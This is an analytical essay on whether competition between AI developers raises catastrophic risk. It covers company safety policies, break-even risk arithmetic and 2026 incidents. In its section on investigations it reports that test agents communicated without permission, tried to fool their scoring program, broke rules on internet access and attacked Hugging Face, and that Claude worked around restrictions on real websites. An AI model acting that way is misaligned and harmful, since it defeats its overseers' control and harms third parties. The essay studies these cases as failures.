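Protein researchers can usually repair hurried work. Hill and Stein found that later teams recovered about three quarters of the quality lost to racing, at a cost of $1.5 billion to $8.8 billion since 1971. Regulators can withdraw a bad drug, though only after it has harmed some patients. If an AI system escaped human control, people might have no chance to correct the mistake.

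That makes it harder to apply these findings to AI, even if haste has the same effect on the people involved. Suppose a careful AI release had a 5 percent chance of catastrophe and a hurried one 15 percent, the same as the rates of severe problems in Carpenter's corrected figures. The chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 40 percent over ten careful releases and about 80 percent over ten hurried ones. Nobody knows the real figures for AI, but removing the rush might not be enough, because a failure rate that is tolerable when each failure harms some patients is far too high when a single failure could harm everyone.

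The studies also measure common problems, so they are weak evidence about disasters. Hausman could not directly measure the risk of a nuclear catastrophe, so she had to assume that reactors with fewer small incidents were also less likely to have a large one. This assumption might not hold for AI, because a developer could fix the faults that annoy customers and leave one that appears only when a system is capable enough to exploit it. A developer whose systems have caused only minor incidents could also become too confident, as NASA did after foam hit many shuttles without destroying one.

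People might be more careful if they knew that a mistake could kill them too. In 1942, when fear of a German bomb was at its height, physicists on the American side considered whether a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere, and calculated that it could not. The race did not stop them from checking for the worst possible outcome. But they could settle the question within months, using known physics and without exploding anything. AI developers have no comparable calculation and would have to rely on tests that could take longer than a rival or a deadline allows.

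## What do the AI companies' own records show?

OpenAI gave safety testers six months with GPT-4 in 2023. Two years later it was giving some of them less than a week with its newest models, according to a Financial Times report summarized in City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*. We can't observe what OpenAI would have done without rivals. But AI companies publish their safety policies and often explain why they change them, so for each change we can ask whether Larch, with no competitor for five years, might have done the same.

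### Less time for testing

According to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025), eight people familiar with the matter told the Financial Times that tests had become less thorough, with less time and fewer resources. One current tester called the change reckless and thought OpenAI should have been growing more cautious.

City AM connects the cuts to OpenAI's race with Google, Meta and xAI. Four days after the story appeared, OpenAI published a new version of its rules for handling dangerous capabilities, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), in which it gave a different reason for wanting faster tests. It said that advances in reasoning let it improve its models more often and with less training, so it needed automated tests that could keep up. Experts would still carry out slower "deep dives" to check that the automated tests were measuring the right things.

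A lone developer like Larch that could release better models more often would also want faster tests, but it would hardly need to finish them in days. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists six systems for which the company had published safety findings, from GPT-4o, released in May 2024, to GPT-4.5, released in February 2025. Larch could have spaced these releases evenly, giving a team that tested them one after another about two months for each. OpenAI released four of the six within five weeks, which would have left the same team little more than a week for each.

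The reported cut in resources is also hard to explain without rivals. A company that releases more models needs more testing in total, and OpenAI, then worth $300 billion, could have paid for it. If the eight people were right, OpenAI was probably cutting corners. But it was also replacing some of its testers' work with automated tests, as a developer without rivals would have done, and people who used to do that work might well see the change as a cut.

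### Permission to relax safeguards

The same framework contains a clause that only a company with rivals would need. If another developer releases a system with dangerous capabilities and without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own safeguards against that danger. It must first confirm that this has happened and announce the adjustment publicly. It must also judge that the overall risk of severe harm will not rise meaningfully, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. OpenAI defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

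OpenAI argues that the other developer would already have created the danger, so OpenAI's own safeguards could prevent less of it. If another company's model will help anyone design a virus, a person whom OpenAI's model refuses can use that one instead. OpenAI does not give losing customers as its reason, and even a charity with no interest in market share could accept the argument. However, safeguards also block some harmless requests and annoy customers, so a company with competitors has an extra reason to decide that its safeguards have become pointless.

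GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* explains that comparing the risk from two models is easier than putting a number on the absolute risk from one, which is very hard because catastrophes are rare and depend on circumstances. But the comparison can go out of date. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards stop 95 percent of attempts to misuse its model and a rival's stop only half. OpenAI could let its own figure fall to 60 percent without helping attackers much, because they would use the rival's model anyway. If the rival then withdrew its model, OpenAI's safeguards would let through 40 percent of attempts instead of 5, and the clause doesn't require OpenAI to restore the old safeguards.

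The least careful developer therefore decides how far the others may relax, much as the most reckless player does in Polborn's model. OpenAI's condition that it must stay more careful than that developer prevents a spiral in which companies keep relaxing in response to one another, but they could still all end up close to the lowest level of care. The clause shows that OpenAI expects rivals to affect how careful it can be, but it only permits OpenAI to relax and doesn't show that it has.

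### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic went further in February 2026 and removed its promise to pause development if it was about to reach a level of capability without the safeguards ready. The promise was part of its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, which listed levels of capability and the safeguards each would require.

Anthropic gave its reasons in version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which described a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace and the world could become less safe. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not happened yet. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, one executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense if competitors were "blazing ahead".

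An appendix to the new policy sets out what Anthropic would do in three situations:

| Situation | Anthropic's commitment | Will it delay? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic has a clear lead | Make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk | Yes, while it has a significant lead |
| All close competitors can make such an argument | Match or exceed their overall safety | Yes, until it does |
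| A competitor adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it | Not necessarily |

The table has no row for the situation that worried Anthropic, in which a close competitor has weak safeguards. Anthropic makes no commitment to delay in that situation.

The first row is the closest any of these companies has come to publishing an answer to the test for racing. Anthropic says that if no rival were close behind, it would wait until it could show that its system was safe enough, so by its own account rivals are the reason it might not wait. But this promise covers only very capable models, roughly those that could produce two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, in one year. It also lapses as soon as Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead, so it does not constrain Anthropic while rivals are close.

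In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Holden Karnofsky (2026), who led the rewrite, instead describes the change mainly as a repair of design flaws. Under the old policy, higher capability levels would probably have required Anthropic to protect its models from theft by state-backed attackers. The company's leaders thought its models might reach those levels within two years. Karnofsky saw no way to have such protection ready in time without pausing, possibly for years, or restricting the models so severely that the effect would be similar.

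The old policy also gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had reached a dangerous level, because the admission could trigger a pause. Larch could have written the same flawed policy and had the same reason not to admit it, since a pause costs any company money. It could also have concluded, as Anthropic did, that it could not achieve some of the required protections. But Larch could pause for two years to work on them and still be in first place.

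Rapid progress, whatever its cause, also made risk harder to assess. Anthropic (2026) wrote that its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue convincingly that they posed little risk. But passing these tests didn't show that the risk was high. To find out, Anthropic supported a large laboratory trial, but such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. When Karnofsky wrote, Anthropic had been investigating for more than nine months since strengthening its safeguards in May 2025, and it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. A developer without competitors would have been just as uncertain on the same schedule, though freer to wait for the results.

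How much Anthropic gave up depends on how firm its pledge had been. Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the pledge always had an escape clause. At first the clause covered only an extreme emergency, such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version let Anthropic relax its safeguards if a rival was about to reach a dangerous level of capability without equivalent safeguards. Williams and Freund already doubted that Anthropic would really pause. Still, they think dropping the pledge makes Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks, because breaking the pledge would have damaged the company's reputation.

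They also note that Anthropic has not weakened any safeguard already in place, but has changed its starting point for future ones. It used to start with strong safeguards, which it could relax if rivals lacked them. Now it starts with weaker ones and will add stronger ones if rivals do the same or if it has a clear lead. This doesn't cut corners on present systems. It mainly removes a reason to stop later, so if Anthropic would have kept the pledge, the most likely effect is on the pace of development.

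### What the leaders say they would do

At Davos in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis whether he would support a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. He answered, "I think so." Dario Amodei agreed that this would be better for the world but said an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach, as Fudenberg and Koh recount.

Karnofsky is less hopeful. He doesn't see the race to powerful AI as a coordination problem, and doubts that the rest of the industry would slow down along with Anthropic. If he means that some developers would keep going regardless of what their rivals did, those developers are moving fast largely because they want to, and an agreement would have to overcome that desire as well as mistrust.

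The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July blamed both causes. They shared Amodei's fear that automated AI research could outrun human control, a danger that doesn't depend on rivals, but they also mentioned the pressure not to slow down alone. The signers included Amodei, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and the Google DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the means of slowing down, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

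On 12 September, Amodei published his essay in favor of pacing, and the heads of three rival laboratories endorsed it within nine hours. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reports that Elon Musk, who had not joined earlier calls for a slowdown, wrote that Amodei was right. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed on the need to pace frontier development, and Hassabis supported the general direction but said the details needed work.

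These statements do not prove that the companies are racing against their own wishes, because they are easy to make and the politics also favored restraint that week. Legislators were demanding action less than two months before the midterm elections, and Berkowitz suggests that putting safety first may have been the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on terms set by others. *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026) reports a warning from Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly, that technology companies have long paid lobbyists to oppose what they say in public.

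Such statements can be weak evidence of a company's sincerity. Suppose we think there is a 50 percent chance that a company sincerely wants everyone to slow down. Suppose also that a sincere company would endorse a slowdown 90 percent of the time, and an insincere one would do so 60 percent of the time to please legislators. An endorsement then raises the chance that the company is sincere only to 60 percent. If the company instead made a sacrifice that half of sincere companies would make, but only a tenth of insincere ones, the chance would rise to 83 percent.

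A few people did make sacrifices. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, left Anthropic that month because he did not want to contribute to what he saw as a race with OpenAI. He accused both companies of gambling with people's lives. Altman said that OpenAI would not sell shares to the public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do. Waiting may have cost the company money, but it doesn't slow research, and OpenAI could have had other reasons to wait.

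Investors' reactions suggest that rivals are not the only source of pressure. In *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, Martin compares the companies' position to a prisoner's dilemma, in which neither wants to slow down without assurance that the other won't take advantage. He also notes that AI stocks fell after the four leaders endorsed a slower pace. If investors wanted speed only so that their company could beat the others, a slowdown by all four should not have troubled them much. They may have been worried about Chinese competitors or chip sales, but they also had a simpler reason to be disappointed, since a slowdown delays profits.

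A lone developer with the same investors would face some of this pressure too. *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (Mills, 2026) cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that companies will spend more than $7 trillion on scaling AI over the next five years. They will have to earn that money back, and Mills thinks this means outpacing competitors. But a monopolist that had borrowed as much would also need to sell products quickly.

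### Did anyone slow down?

David Sacks, a former official in the Trump administration, challenged OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, people would know that their statements were a bid to shape regulation in their own favor or an election-season trick. This test is unfair because a company that sincerely wants everyone to slow down may still refuse to do it alone. But if a company does slow down alone, competition must have constrained it less than it claimed.

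OpenAI has stopped some of its work, at least briefly, even though Google and Anthropic were close behind. After its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July, it delayed its most advanced reinforcement learning runs, in which models learn by trial and error, and locked away the model mainly responsible. In August it restricted work on its Astra models because of their possible hacking abilities.

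But OpenAI did not stop for long. Even during the August restrictions, its researchers moved most of the idle computing power to other models. It released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. On 6 September, Pachocki wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer. On 8 September, OpenAI revealed that an unreleased model more powerful than Astra had solved one of the most famous open problems in mathematics.

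The September endorsements included no speed limit or starting date, and Berkowitz was waiting to see whether the leaders agreed on what "slow" meant. The White House accord doesn't limit speed either. By October, OpenAI's researchers were using far more AI than in August. Heavier use doesn't necessarily mean faster progress, and some of it may have gone into safety work, but we would not expect to see it at a company that was slowing down.

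OpenAI's record fits a company that will pause for a specific danger it has found, but not for the general danger its leaders describe. Rivalry could explain this, since a company is unlikely to lose its place by pausing for a few weeks but might lose it by pausing for a year. But Larch might also behave this way if it believed that the value of its next system outweighed a danger it couldn't yet identify.

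### What the investigations blame

The Hugging Face incident began during safety work in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing how well several models could hack in order to decide what safeguards they needed. The agents were supposed to work alone and without internet access. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of them shared messages on an improvised message board, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many had accidentally received impossible tasks. They were mainly looking for ways to fool the program that would score their work.

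OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) identifies four patterns in the models' behavior: cheating to earn higher scores, continuing to try when a task seemed impossible, communicating without permission and adopting one another's goals. During training, OpenAI had unintentionally rewarded some of the cheating. The test had 898 tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had ever solved. These unsolved tasks accounted for 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI had also applied weaker safeguards than it uses in its public products.

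Each of the four patterns could occur at Larch, and competition is not one of them. The main model was an internal prototype that OpenAI did not intend to release, according to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, so it had no launch date to meet. A rival may have influenced how soon OpenAI trained such a capable model, but a training process can reward cheating at any company.

METR's investigation could not have settled whether OpenAI was in too much of a hurry. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, spent six days at OpenAI studying how the agents behaved. Their remit did not cover OpenAI's own investigation, its plans for preventing another incident, or the earlier incidents during training. The researchers took no payment except free use of OpenAI's models. They acknowledged that their wish not to discourage companies from inviting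 outsiders in future influenced some decisions about how they wrote and edited their findings, but they stood by their conclusions.

OpenAI's account contains one sign of possible haste. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using a message board and found cases of forbidden internet access. In early July, heavy activity by the agents caused an outage. The leaders who handled it did not know about the message board or understand its importance. They repaired some weaknesses, and the hacking tests resumed within days. The agents soon built a new message board. OpenAI had continued the tests before it understood the warning, much as NASA kept flying shuttles after foam hit one in October 2002.

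With more time, somebody might have connected the outage with what the other team had seen in May. But information also gets lost in organizations that are in no hurry, and OpenAI is still reviewing how this happened. It has since promised to use significantly more computing power to monitor its agents' reasoning. Presumably it could have done some of this earlier, but that computing power could also have gone into building better models. A developer without competitors would have faced the same choice, but would have had less to lose by choosing monitoring.

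In October 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude had also taken unintended actions on real websites during evaluations and internal use. In most cases the model met a restriction and worked around it instead of stopping. This behavior resembles the persistence OpenAI found in its agents, and it too could happen at a company with no rivals. Anthropic considered the impact minimal, but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

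## Can racing reduce risk by keeping careful developers in front?

Anthropic's leaders think AI could be catastrophic, but they believe the company makes the world safer by competing at the frontier. In the second part of his essay on pacing, published in November 2026, Amodei writes that Anthropic was founded on the idea that if it built AI carefully enough, the overall risk could be lower than if the company had never existed.

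Four different claims could support this belief, and each could be true without the others:

| Claim | Test |
|---|---|
| A careful leader can spend its lead on safety | Does the leader slow down, and does this protect people from whoever comes second? |
| Rivals copy a successful company's safety practices | Do they adopt costly practices that they would otherwise have avoided? |
| Having the best models improves safety research | Could researchers do the same work without helping to build those models? |
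| A frontier company has a voice in policy | Do laws become safer, or only more convenient for the company? |

Amodei's argument relies mainly on other companies copying Anthropic, which is the basis of his "race to the top". They can use the safety methods that Anthropic publishes. Responsible practices also attract talented people, so rivals have to match them to compete for staff. He denies that this means rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI.

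But he admits that being ahead, which gives a company the most influence over the others, also speeds up the whole field. If Anthropic moves faster than it otherwise would to keep that influence, it is racing, however good its reasons. The benefits then have to outweigh the danger of the extra speed.

### How much must the odds improve?

Suppose careful and careless developers are equally likely to build the first extremely powerful AI. Suppose also that the chance of catastrophe is 10 percent if a careful developer builds it and 30 percent if a careless one does. The overall chance is then 20 percent.

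Another careful developer now joins, and everyone hurries because of the new competitor. This adds five percentage points to the danger whoever wins, so a careful winner faces 15 percent and a careless one 35 percent. If the odds of winning stay the same, the overall chance rises to 25 percent. To bring it back to 20, joining must make a careful winner more likely:

required gain = added danger / (careless risk − careful risk) = 5 / 20 = 25 percentage points

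The careful side's chance of winning would have to rise from 50 to 75 percent just to break even. The table shows the required gain for other values:

| Danger added by joining | Careful winner 20 points safer | 10 points safer | 5 points safer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 10 points | 20 points | 40 points |
| 5 points | 25 points | 50 points | 100 points |
| 10 points | 50 points | 100 points | Impossible |

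One new company may not shift the odds that much. If one careful and one careless developer are evenly matched, adding a second careful developer of the same strength raises the careful side's chance of winning from 50 to 67 percent, which is not enough in this example. If the only developer is careless, adding an equally strong careful one raises the chance from zero to 50 percent, which is more than enough. The case for joining is strongest when nobody careful is in the race and weakens as more careful developers join.

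The added danger could also be much larger than five points. In Gan's model, one of three laboratories can lower the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 57 percent by slowing down even if the other two do not, so racing adds 18 points. Racing raises that laboratory's chance of winning by at most 33 percentage points. If Gan's figures are right, a careful laboratory would have to be at least 54 points safer than its rivals to justify racing on these grounds.

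Amodei's race to the top could reduce risk even if the careful side became no more likely to win. If the newcomer's rivals copied enough of its practices to lower a careless winner's risk from 35 to 25 percent, the overall chance of catastrophe would return to 20 percent. But a careful winner would then be only 10 points safer than a careless one, so winning would matter half as much. Anthropic therefore has less reason to hurry to be first as its rivals adopt more of its practices.

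### Spending a lead

Larch's risk stayed at about 30 percent when it saved six months by rushing the early stretch of its work, in which it learned little about safety. Suppose Rowan gains a six-month lead the same way. If it uses the whole lead to extend the later stretch from twelve months to eighteen, the risk falls to 23 percent, and all of that reduction comes from the extra time in the later stretch.

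A developer might not slow down once it is ahead. In the online race game, the players in front were, if anything, slightly more likely to choose unsafe development. Companies also have large spending commitments to meet. Global Times' *GT Economic Investigates* (2026) lists Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power, including $35 billion from Lambda, $45 billion from Nscale and more than $100 billion from Amazon. A company with commitments this large would find it expensive to keep a finished system off the market for six months.

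Amodei writes that Anthropic has many times given up revenue or large parts of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thinks this is true of some of its decisions but not others. He adds in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that circumstances sometimes leave the company little choice, which makes it hard to infer its values from its decisions.

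Even if the leader does slow down, the careless developer behind it may still finish. Suppose a careful developer releases a system with a 15 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, and six months later a careless one releases a system with a 35 percent chance. If neither system affects the other, the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 45 percent, regardless of which developer finishes first.

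So the order matters only if the first system changes what happens next. Amodei expects carefully built AI to be among the best defenses against AI that others build carelessly or use maliciously. If the first system halved the danger from the second, the total would fall to 30 percent. *Racing to the Precipice* makes the much stronger assumption that only the winner's precautions matter. Anyone who wants to keep careful developers in front needs to explain how those developers' systems would protect the world from later ones.

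### Have rivals copied Anthropic?

The best evidence about copying comes from the companies' frontier safety policies, which set out how they will test for severe dangers and respond to them. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, and *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* confirms that the company hoped others would introduce similar policies. According to Williams and Freund, eleven other companies have done so, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI.

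Anthropic can't take all the credit. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) explains that METR, which does not build frontier models, introduced the idea earlier in 2023. In May 2024, sixteen companies promised at an international summit in Seoul to publish such policies, and four more joined them later. Only OpenAI and Google DeepMind had followed Anthropic before the summit, so pressure from governments may explain the other nine policies at least as well as Anthropic's example does. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* names six companies that made this promise but had published no policy, including Mistral AI in France and Zhipu AI in China.

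Anthropic was not in front in September 2023 either, when most people considered OpenAI's GPT-4 the most capable model. The best-known success of the race to the top therefore started with a company that was behind. Amodei accepts that the strategy works from behind, though less powerfully, and Mowshowitz uses this to argue against trying to lead.

The rivals' policies are also weaker than their number suggests. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, December 2025) scored all twelve policies on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic came first with 34 percent, Cohere came last with 8 percent, and the median was 18 percent. A company that matched the best of the twelve on every criterion would have scored 54 percent. Anthropic scored 75 percent for having a senior executive responsible for risk, for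 example, but the median for that criterion was zero.

These scores measure what companies wrote, not what they did. They also don't show what the companies would have written without Anthropic's example, and some might have published nothing. Rivals seem to have readily copied the idea of having a policy but been slower to copy the parts that would constrain them.

Eight of the twelve policies contained conditions for halting development. Anthropic's was one of them, but two months later the company dropped its pledge to pause. Williams and Freund worry that other companies will use this as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. Stelling and colleagues see a similar danger in policies that measure a company's risk against its competitors'.

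Amodei also says that when a recruit joins Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. He says that once a few recruits have done this, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Mowshowitz likes the idea, but suspects that some recruits praise a practice because they want to fit in at Anthropic, which could mislead rivals about what recruits care about.

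If Amodei is right, competition for staff can improve safety much as competition for customers can. But it should work best for practices that employees can see and that burden the company less than losing those employees would. A company might publish more safety research to attract a few excellent researchers, but it is much less likely to delay a product by a year for the same reason.

### Research and influence at the frontier

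Safety researchers need capable models to study. Amodei says they could not have learned much about deception or cyberattacks from the models of 2023. But researchers don't have to work for the company that builds the models. METR and Redwood Research studied OpenAI's agents after the Hugging Face incident, and Anthropic has begun to work with embedded evaluators, outsiders who have much the same access as employees.

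Outsiders have this access only as long as the companies allow it, and OpenAI's investigators had just six days. A developer can study its own models for as long as it likes. But a developer a few months behind the leader would have nearly the same opportunities, so this is a reason to stay close to the frontier rather than to be first.

Access to the best models has not yet solved the problem of aligning superintelligence either. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that the company had no plan for doing so and was not clearly on track to get one (Fortune, 2026). He put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade at more than 10 percent. Researchers may still find a solution, and being at the frontier may help them. Until they do, a careful winner may not be much safer than a careless one. The right-hand column of the break-even table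 covers this case.

Some evidence supports the argument about political influence. Anthropic helped to show that a company could write a safety policy, and Williams and Freund report that the companies' policies became a foundation for regulation, including in California. The state's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish such policies and allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of them.

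But a million dollars is less than a millionth of what investors thought Anthropic was worth in November 2026. A law that punishes companies for breaking their own promises also gives them a reason to promise less.

A company at the frontier can also use its influence to protect itself. In October 2026, *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discussed a leaked draft of an AI bill from Anthropic. Mowshowitz found the draft stronger than a rival proposal in some ways and weaker in others. It would also have overridden so much state law that he didn't think it was clearly better than passing nothing. The following month, Amodei wrote that a federal law should mainly set a minimum standard and that states should be free to go further in most areas. Mowshowitz strongly agreed.

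Having the best models doesn't guarantee that politicians will listen. In July 2026, Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* described the company as isolated even though its models topped most independent rankings and investors valued it at $965 billion. Axios also reported that workers at rival laboratories increasingly shared Anthropic's worry about the pace of AI. This may be a better sign of the company's influence than its standing in Washington, although those workers could also have grown worried from watching their own companies' systems.

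### Who is the careful one?

Almost any developer can believe that it is more careful than the others. Katja Grace made this point in Time magazine in 2023 by comparing AI developers to a crowd on thin ice, with riches on the far shore. Everyone could get there by stepping carefully. But one person reasons that although sprinting might break the ice, Bob might sprint anyway, and "I can sprint more carefully than Bob".

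The industry's history fits her description. Elon Musk and Sam Altman helped found OpenAI in 2015 partly because they did not trust Google to develop AI safely. Amodei and several colleagues later left OpenAI and founded Anthropic. Musk started xAI in 2023 and also presented it as a safer alternative. Each new company added to the competition the others faced.

Suppose three developers join a race, each believing that it alone is careful, and each raises the danger by five points, for a total of fifteen. But they can't all improve the odds that a careful developer wins by as much as they expect, because each counts the other two as careless.

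Even honest mistakes lead to too many entrants. Suppose joining would do more harm than good, and ten possible founders consider it independently. If each has a 10 percent chance of wrongly concluding that it would help, there is about a 65 percent chance that at least one joins. Philosophers call this the unilateralist's curse. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* describes a similar problem among developers who are already racing, where the least cautious one can determine what happens to everyone.

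Founders usually also assume that somebody else will build the technology anyway. Grace argued in her 2022 essay that people often avoid valuable technologies, or develop them far more slowly than they could, because they worry about safety or ethics. For example, scientists in most countries have barely pursued human cloning, even though their governments have no explicit agreement against it. This argument was a better reply to Anthropic's founders in 2021 than it is now, when several other companies would keep developing AI if Anthropic closed.

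Grace's most important objection is that no developer may win the race. In an ordinary arms race, one side can get ahead and defeat the other. With AI, "the winner may be advanced AI itself", in which case even the side that finishes first loses by rushing. In the break-even calculation, this means the risk is very high whether the winner is careful or careless. If a careful winner has a 60 percent chance of losing control and a careless one 65 percent, replacing the careless winner with the careful one lowers the risk by only five percentage points. A developer that adds more than five points of risk by joining the race therefore raises the overall risk, however much it improves the odds of a careful winner.

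Anthropic may still be right to compete, because nobody knows how much difference care would make. But the worse someone thinks the alignment problem is, the weaker this reason for racing becomes. Mowshowitz likewise writes that the race to the top makes sense only if careful work and moderate caution can reduce the risk to an acceptable level, and he doesn't think Anthropic's "top" is nearly high enough.

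The dispute became a public campaign in November 2026, when the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published *The MisAnthropic Statement* the day before Anthropic's shares went on sale. Its signers accuse Anthropic of racing to be first to build the self-improving AI that the company warns about, and conclude that it is "not a safe AI company". More than 1,000 people signed within a week, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) in *AISN #86*.

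In *'Not a safe AI company'*, Constantin (2026) reports that the organizers mainly accuse Anthropic of presenting recursive self-improvement to investors as a core advantage, dropping its commitments to pause, and lobbying to weaken AI safety bills. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center, said the signers were united by alarm at a company that had talked itself into equating its own power with "the greater good".

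The signatories agree on little else. One of them, Guillaume Verdon, founded a movement that wants people to build AI as fast as possible, so he is unlikely to have signed because he objects to speed. The statement also doesn't claim that other developers are more careful. Anthropic could be unsafe and still be safer than its rivals, as its first place in Stelling and colleagues' scores suggests. Racing would then reduce the risk only if Anthropic were sufficiently safer than its rivals.

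Amodei defends Anthropic against this kind of criticism in an essay from the same month. He concedes that the company has made many mistakes, but thinks its record supports the strategy. He also writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

Nate Soares, who signed the statement, says careful racing is not enough. In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, posted as So8res (2026), he says he isn't sure whether it is right to build a technology that threatens everyone because you can do it more safely than your competitors. But he is sure that anyone who does so must also do everything they can to change the circumstances. Amodei could reply that he has asked for legal limits on speed, but Soares objects that Amodei still avoids stating the danger plainly. Soares writes that when the journalist Anderson Cooper asked Amodei whether he earnestly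 believed that AI could kill all humans, Amodei changed the subject.

### A lead for democracies

Some people defend a race between countries but would not defend one between companies. In June 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, who co-wrote *Existential Risk and Growth*, urged the United States to compete fiercely with China. He thought a healthy lead would let it "cash in" some of its advantage to get safety right, and then oversee an international safety regime from a position of strength. Anthropic publicly committed itself to American leadership in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (Amodei, 2025). In his November 2026 essay, Amodei rejects the idea that his company should rush to beat unsafe developers, but writes that authoritarian states must not be allowed to build AI first.

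These positions are compatible because states differ from companies in two ways. No legislature can bind both Washington and Beijing the way one can bind both Anthropic and OpenAI. An authoritarian government could also use AI it fully controlled to make its rule permanent. If we count that as a catastrophe and think it adds another 20 points to the risk from an authoritarian win, the difference in risk between the two winners grows from 20 points to 40. A race that adds five points of risk then has to improve the democratic side's odds of winning by only 12.5 points to offset that.

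*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* accepts that permanent totalitarian rule is a reasonable fear, but finds Aschenbrenner's plan unconvincing. For the plan to work, China would have to let the United States reach superintelligence without attacking first. The United States would then have to intimidate China into accepting its safety rules, or disarm it without unacceptable losses. The United States would also have to care enough about safety to use its lead to make AI safer, and the Trump administration has shown little concern about alignment. An American monopoly on superintelligence could also help a dictator take power in the United States.

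A race between countries adds dangers that a race between companies doesn't. Each government might let AI make more military decisions, perhaps even about nuclear weapons, to react faster. A government that feared falling permanently behind might start a war while it still could, and the United States and China could already end up fighting over Taiwan, which supplies much of the world's advanced chips. War over AI is not very likely at present, because politicians tend to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction and both countries have nuclear weapons. It becomes more likely if one side can see that the other's AI is rapidly improving itself. For racing to reduce risk overall, the better odds of a careful developer staying in front have to outweigh these dangers too.

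China may not be racing. Neither China nor the United States has imposed the level of secrecy on AI that surrounded early nuclear weapons, and China does not clearly talk or act in public as if it wants to beat the United States to superintelligence. The United States has also loosened its limits on selling advanced chips to China. But an American effort to stay ahead could convince Chinese leaders that they are in a race, and they may then feel forced to compete.

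Amodei's plan partly avoids this problem, because it relies on restricting China's supply of chips. A country that holds its rival back doesn't have to hurry, so it can spend more time on safety. He also wants the United States to cooperate with China on safety, and welcomes a new hotline on which the two governments can report AI incidents.

Chinese critics see the plan as a way to preserve American dominance. Liang Huaixin, a researcher at a Beijing university, told Global Times that the demands were framed as safety but meant to protect America's advantage. Another analyst, Zhang Xiaorong, thought the leading companies wanted to turn a short-lived technical lead into lasting barriers for everyone else. Asked about Amodei's warning, a spokesman for China's Foreign Ministry said fear-mongering and confrontation would hamper efforts to govern AI.

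Global Times is a state-run newspaper, and China has an interest in ending the chip restrictions. But the criticism matters even if it is unfair, because a joint slowdown needs China's agreement. In *Racing to Ruin*, two firms that might have stopped together race until disaster if each thinks the other is unlikely to be reasonable. Export controls could therefore lengthen the American lead while making China less willing to slow down. The United States would then have to make AI safe before China caught up, and hope its own developers chose to use the time for safety.

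## Does the cause of the speed change the remedy?

A government could regulate its developers, but the best rule depends on what makes them dangerous. If speed itself is the danger, the government should limit every developer's pace, including Larch's. If the danger is that competitors cut corners, it could set common safety requirements without limiting speed. If rivalry causes both the haste and the corner-cutting, the rules have to bind all developers at once. And if what matters most is which developer reaches advanced AI first, the government should protect the most careful developer's lead.

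The formula for Larch's risk gives a rough estimate of the harm a wrong diagnosis would do. Suppose Larch and Rowan both release in twelve months, but competition has halved Rowan's rate of safety learning, from 0.1 to 0.05. Without rivals, Rowan would take eighteen months and learn at the full rate.

| Remedy | Rowan's risk | Larch's risk |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46% | 30% |
| Safety requirements that restore the full learning rate | 30% | 30% |
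| A minimum of 24 months between systems | 34% | 19% |
| No rivals | 23% | 30% |

Ending the rivalry helps Rowan most but does nothing for Larch, which never had a rival. The safety requirements don't help Larch either, because it already meets them. Only the speed limit makes both laboratories safer. With both the speed limit and the safety requirements, Rowan's risk would also fall to 19 percent. Since an outsider can't easily tell the two laboratories apart, a government has a good reason to combine remedies.

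### Audits without a speed limit

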